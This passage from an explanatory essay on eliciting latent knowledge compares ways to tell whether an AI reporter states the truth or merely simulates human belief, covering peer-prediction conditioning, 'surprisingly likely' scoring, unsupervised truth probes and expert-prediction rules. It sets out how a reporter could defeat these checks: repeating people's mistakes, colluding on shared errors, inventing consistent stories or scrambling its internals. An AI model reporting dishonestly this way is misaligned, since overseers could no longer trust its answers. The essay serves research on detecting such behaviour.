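The last column conditions on human belief, the cue here, just as the earlier remedy conditioned on essay length. Among questions to which people believe the answer is "yes", each translator answers "no" to 18%. If their answers were independent, both would answer "no" to about 3%, but both do so for 9%, because people are sometimes wrong and both translators detect it. The simulators depart from human belief only through their own separate errors, so their answers are independent once human belief is held fixed.

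Conditioning removes the reward for simulating people but gives a group of simulators no reason to stop, so the incentives change less than they appear to in the table. Without conditioning, a single translator among simulators earns 0.29 bits and would earn more by becoming a simulator. With conditioning, the translator and the simulators all earn nothing.

With the same numbers, suppose a model forecasts human belief perfectly and a developer investigates every question where the model's own answer differs from its forecast. A translator's answer differs on 18% of questions, and the translator is right in exactly half of those cases, so the developer would find 90% of people's mistakes. A simulator's answer differs on only 2% of questions, and investigating those would reveal 2% of the mistakes. If a model rarely disagrees with people, it may therefore be a simulator, or people may rarely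 be wrong.

### When conditioning fails

The remedy requires an accurate estimate of human belief. If the organiser's estimate is wrong on a random 10% of questions, conditioning on it leaves the simulators with 0.31 bits and the translators with 0.17. The simulators earn more because they share accurate information about human belief that the estimate lacks. With these numbers, the translators earn more only if the estimate is wrong on fewer than about 4% of questions.

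An organiser might measure human beliefs accurately but choose the wrong people to measure. If the reporters simulate experts, conditioning on the beliefs of ordinary evaluators will not remove everything the reporters share. Christiano and colleagues found the same difficulty with better labels, since the reporter could always simulate someone better informed.

Models can also share errors that people don't make. Suppose both reporters repeat a website that is right 80% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to people's. If each copies it with a 2% chance of error, their reports share 0.61 bits of information even after the organiser conditions on human belief. This is nearly seven times what the translators earn, although the reporters are right only 79% of the time.

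The shared pattern may have nothing to do with the question. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same. ARC replied that a reporter could use the predictor's internal state to pick a random story that fits the footage. Two reporters that did this in the same way would agree, and conditioning on human belief would not reveal that their story was invented.

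Another proposal was to penalise a reporter if its internal calculations help to predict what people will believe. ARC's counterexample is a simulator whose calculations are so scrambled that they are useless for any other purpose. Conditioning avoids this problem because it depends only on the reporter's answers, but this also means it cannot detect how the reporter produced them.

### Surprisingly likely answers

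An early test of related ideas on language models did not ask for forecasts at all. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, started from the observation that models repeat popular misconceptions found in human writing. He scored each possible answer by the ratio

P(answer | question) / P(answer | "?"),

where the second probability is the one the model gives to the same text after a bare question mark. Like the peer truth serum, this favours an answer that is more common in response to the question than it is in general.

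In one of Goel's examples, the question is which Dutch city houses the country's government. To illustrate with made-up numbers, a model might give Amsterdam a probability of 0.5 after the question and 0.05 after a bare question mark, for a score of 10. The Hague, the correct answer, would score higher if its probabilities were 0.3 and 0.01, for a score of 30.

Goel tested the score by having models choose from a list of answers to each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which are designed to attract false answers. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for four of the seven models. The middle column uses an average over each answer's tokens (words or parts of words) so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.

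| Model | Most probable answer | Most probable per token | Surprisingly likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 36 | 36 | 52 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 34 | 54 | 58 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 43 | 55 | 59 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 37 | 51 | 58 |

The gain over choosing the most probable answer reaches 24 points for LLaMA-2 7B, but averaging over tokens alone gains 20. Like averaging, dividing by the second probability removes much of the penalty on long answers, so a large part of the gain may have nothing to do with misconceptions. Choosing the most probable answer also scored very low to begin with. On average, just under half of the listed answers are correct, so choosing at random would have beaten it.

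Results varied greatly by subject. For LLaMA-2 7B, accuracy rose from 33% to 73% on common misconceptions and from 4% to 74% on questions that invite confusion between people. Accuracy fell from 86% to 29% on logical falsehoods, such as whether all real numbers are real numbers, and from 75% to 8% on misinformation. In several subjects where the score did badly, the benchmark's correct answer was often "I have no comment", which is not especially likely after any particular question.

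The score did not simply reverse the model's choices. LLaMA-2 7B answered 161 questions correctly under both methods, while the new method corrected 313 wrong answers and made 120 correct ones wrong. On two tests of everyday reasoning that were not designed to mislead models, accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

The score's main limitation is that it does not measure what people believe about the question, so it can favour a misconception that people associate closely with the question. For example, it is a misconception that Adam and Eve ate an apple, but "apple" is much more likely after a question about the forbidden fruit than after a bare question mark. These models are now several generations old. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues later polled newer models to test the surprisingly popular rule, a related but different method, and found no reliable gain.

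### Looking for truth inside the network

ARC suspects that better data alone will not solve the problem, and that training will have to account for a model's internal structure. One way to do this is with a *probe*, a simple function that uses a network's internal activations to estimate whether a statement is true. *Discovering latent knowledge in language models without supervision*, by Burns and co-authors (2022), introduced a way to train probes without labels, so the probes cannot learn human mistakes from labels.

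The method takes each question twice, once with the answer "yes" attached and once with "no". The probe gives the two versions probabilities p and p′ of being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

(p + p′ − 1)² + min(p, p′)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for contradictory answers. The second term prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to every answer.

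This formula does not depend on which answer is true. A probe gets a perfect score if it gives 1 to whichever answer people would believe and 0 to the other. It also gets a perfect score if it always gives 1 to the false answer and 0 to the true one, just as honest and swapped reports get the same score under the truth serum.

Farquhar and co-authors showed in 2023 that this ambiguity matters in practice. When the prompt described a character's opinion, the method could find a probe that detected whether a statement matched that opinion instead of whether it was true.

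Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods. Some used no labels, and others learned from labelled easy questions in the hope that this would carry over to hard ones. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to identify the correct solution to a mathematics problem. The researchers added a distracting feature to one of the two solutions at random:

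| Added feature | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A character agrees with the solution | fell by more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | within 2 points |

In another test, the task was to label political statements as factually correct or incorrect. Almost all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts, even though the prompt was about the facts. Canavan and colleagues conclude that most methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the model's representation. Combining many probes helped in only some cases.

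Even these results overstate how well the probes trained without labels work, because the researchers used known answers to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true". The researchers list human beliefs among the features that could be more prominent than truth, but did not test them directly. Their closest test looked at the character's agreement, which is one person's opinion stated in the prompt. A simulator would have to work out what people believe without reading it in the prompt, and the experiment does not show how prominent such a prediction is inside a model.

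Sometimes the truth is prominent enough in a model's knowledge for an unsupervised method to find it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that looks for labels that are consistent and can be predicted from one another. On a task where human annotators reached about 60% accuracy, it reached 80%. This matched the accuracy of training on correct labels, so the method cannot just have copied human belief. It did no better than guessing when the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, because no model would connect that rule with poetic quality.

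Probes trained with some labels can also work on new kinds of questions, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports reasonable results with limited supervision. But it says the main difficulty is finding patterns that remain reliable on questions people cannot verify. A developer looking for hidden knowledge will usually be asking such questions, with no answer key to reveal a failure.

### Who can predict whom

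In slides about their work, Qiu and colleagues propose using people's predictions of one another to find out which of two respondents knows more. They begin by asking how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. Most people say three, but the answer is four. As with Maine and Florida, someone who knows the answer can also predict the common mistake.

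In the slides, this becomes the rule that Alice is the stronger expert if she can predict Bob's answer but he cannot predict hers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this rule could help people elicit latent knowledge and evaluate models that know more than they do.

The rule does separate the two reporters in the diamond example. A translator answers that the diamond is gone and can predict that people will say it is in place, but people would not predict the translator's answer. They would predict a simulator's answer, because it matches their own. However, a model that predicts people accurately and answers the main question at random would also pass. The slides acknowledge this problem, which resembles ARC's counterexample to rewarding varied answers.

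Qiu and colleagues therefore moved to the design described earlier, in which a separate expert makes the predictions. This removes the reward for random answers, but Alice now earns nothing for revealing something that only she knows and that does not help predict anyone else's answer. A theft that only one predictor has detected is an example.

The slides suggest using a large and varied group of models and people, which makes collusion harder and means Alice can never be sure she is the only one who knows. Qiu and colleagues describe these measures as closer to heuristics than to robust solutions. The measures are more promising for facts that several models have worked out separately than for facts that one model knows through its access to special data.

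*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model to give the answers that suit evaluators of different quality, then asks it for the answer that would suit an ideal evaluator. In effect, this replaces one forecast of human belief with forecasts for a series of increasingly good evaluators. Developers can check the forecasts for real evaluators but not the one for the ideal evaluator, so a model could answer for the ideal evaluator with the beliefs of the best evaluator it has seen.

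For ordinary questions, it may be enough to ask a capable model directly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about a case from many of its responses, then measures how well a single stated probability can replace them. For the best models, the single answer recovers over 90% of the predictive performance. This is good evidence that these models' direct answers to a question are closely related to their other responses to it. But a model that consistently simulated human belief could pass the same test, because both measures come from its outputs.

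A developer can test for simulation more directly by staging cases in which she knows the truth and the evaluators do not, such as a theft hidden from the camera. If the reporter repeatedly gives the evaluators' mistaken answer while the predictor's forecasts depend on the theft, the reporter is probably simulating the evaluators. A correct answer is weaker evidence of honesty, because a reporter that simulates someone as well informed as the developer would also give it.
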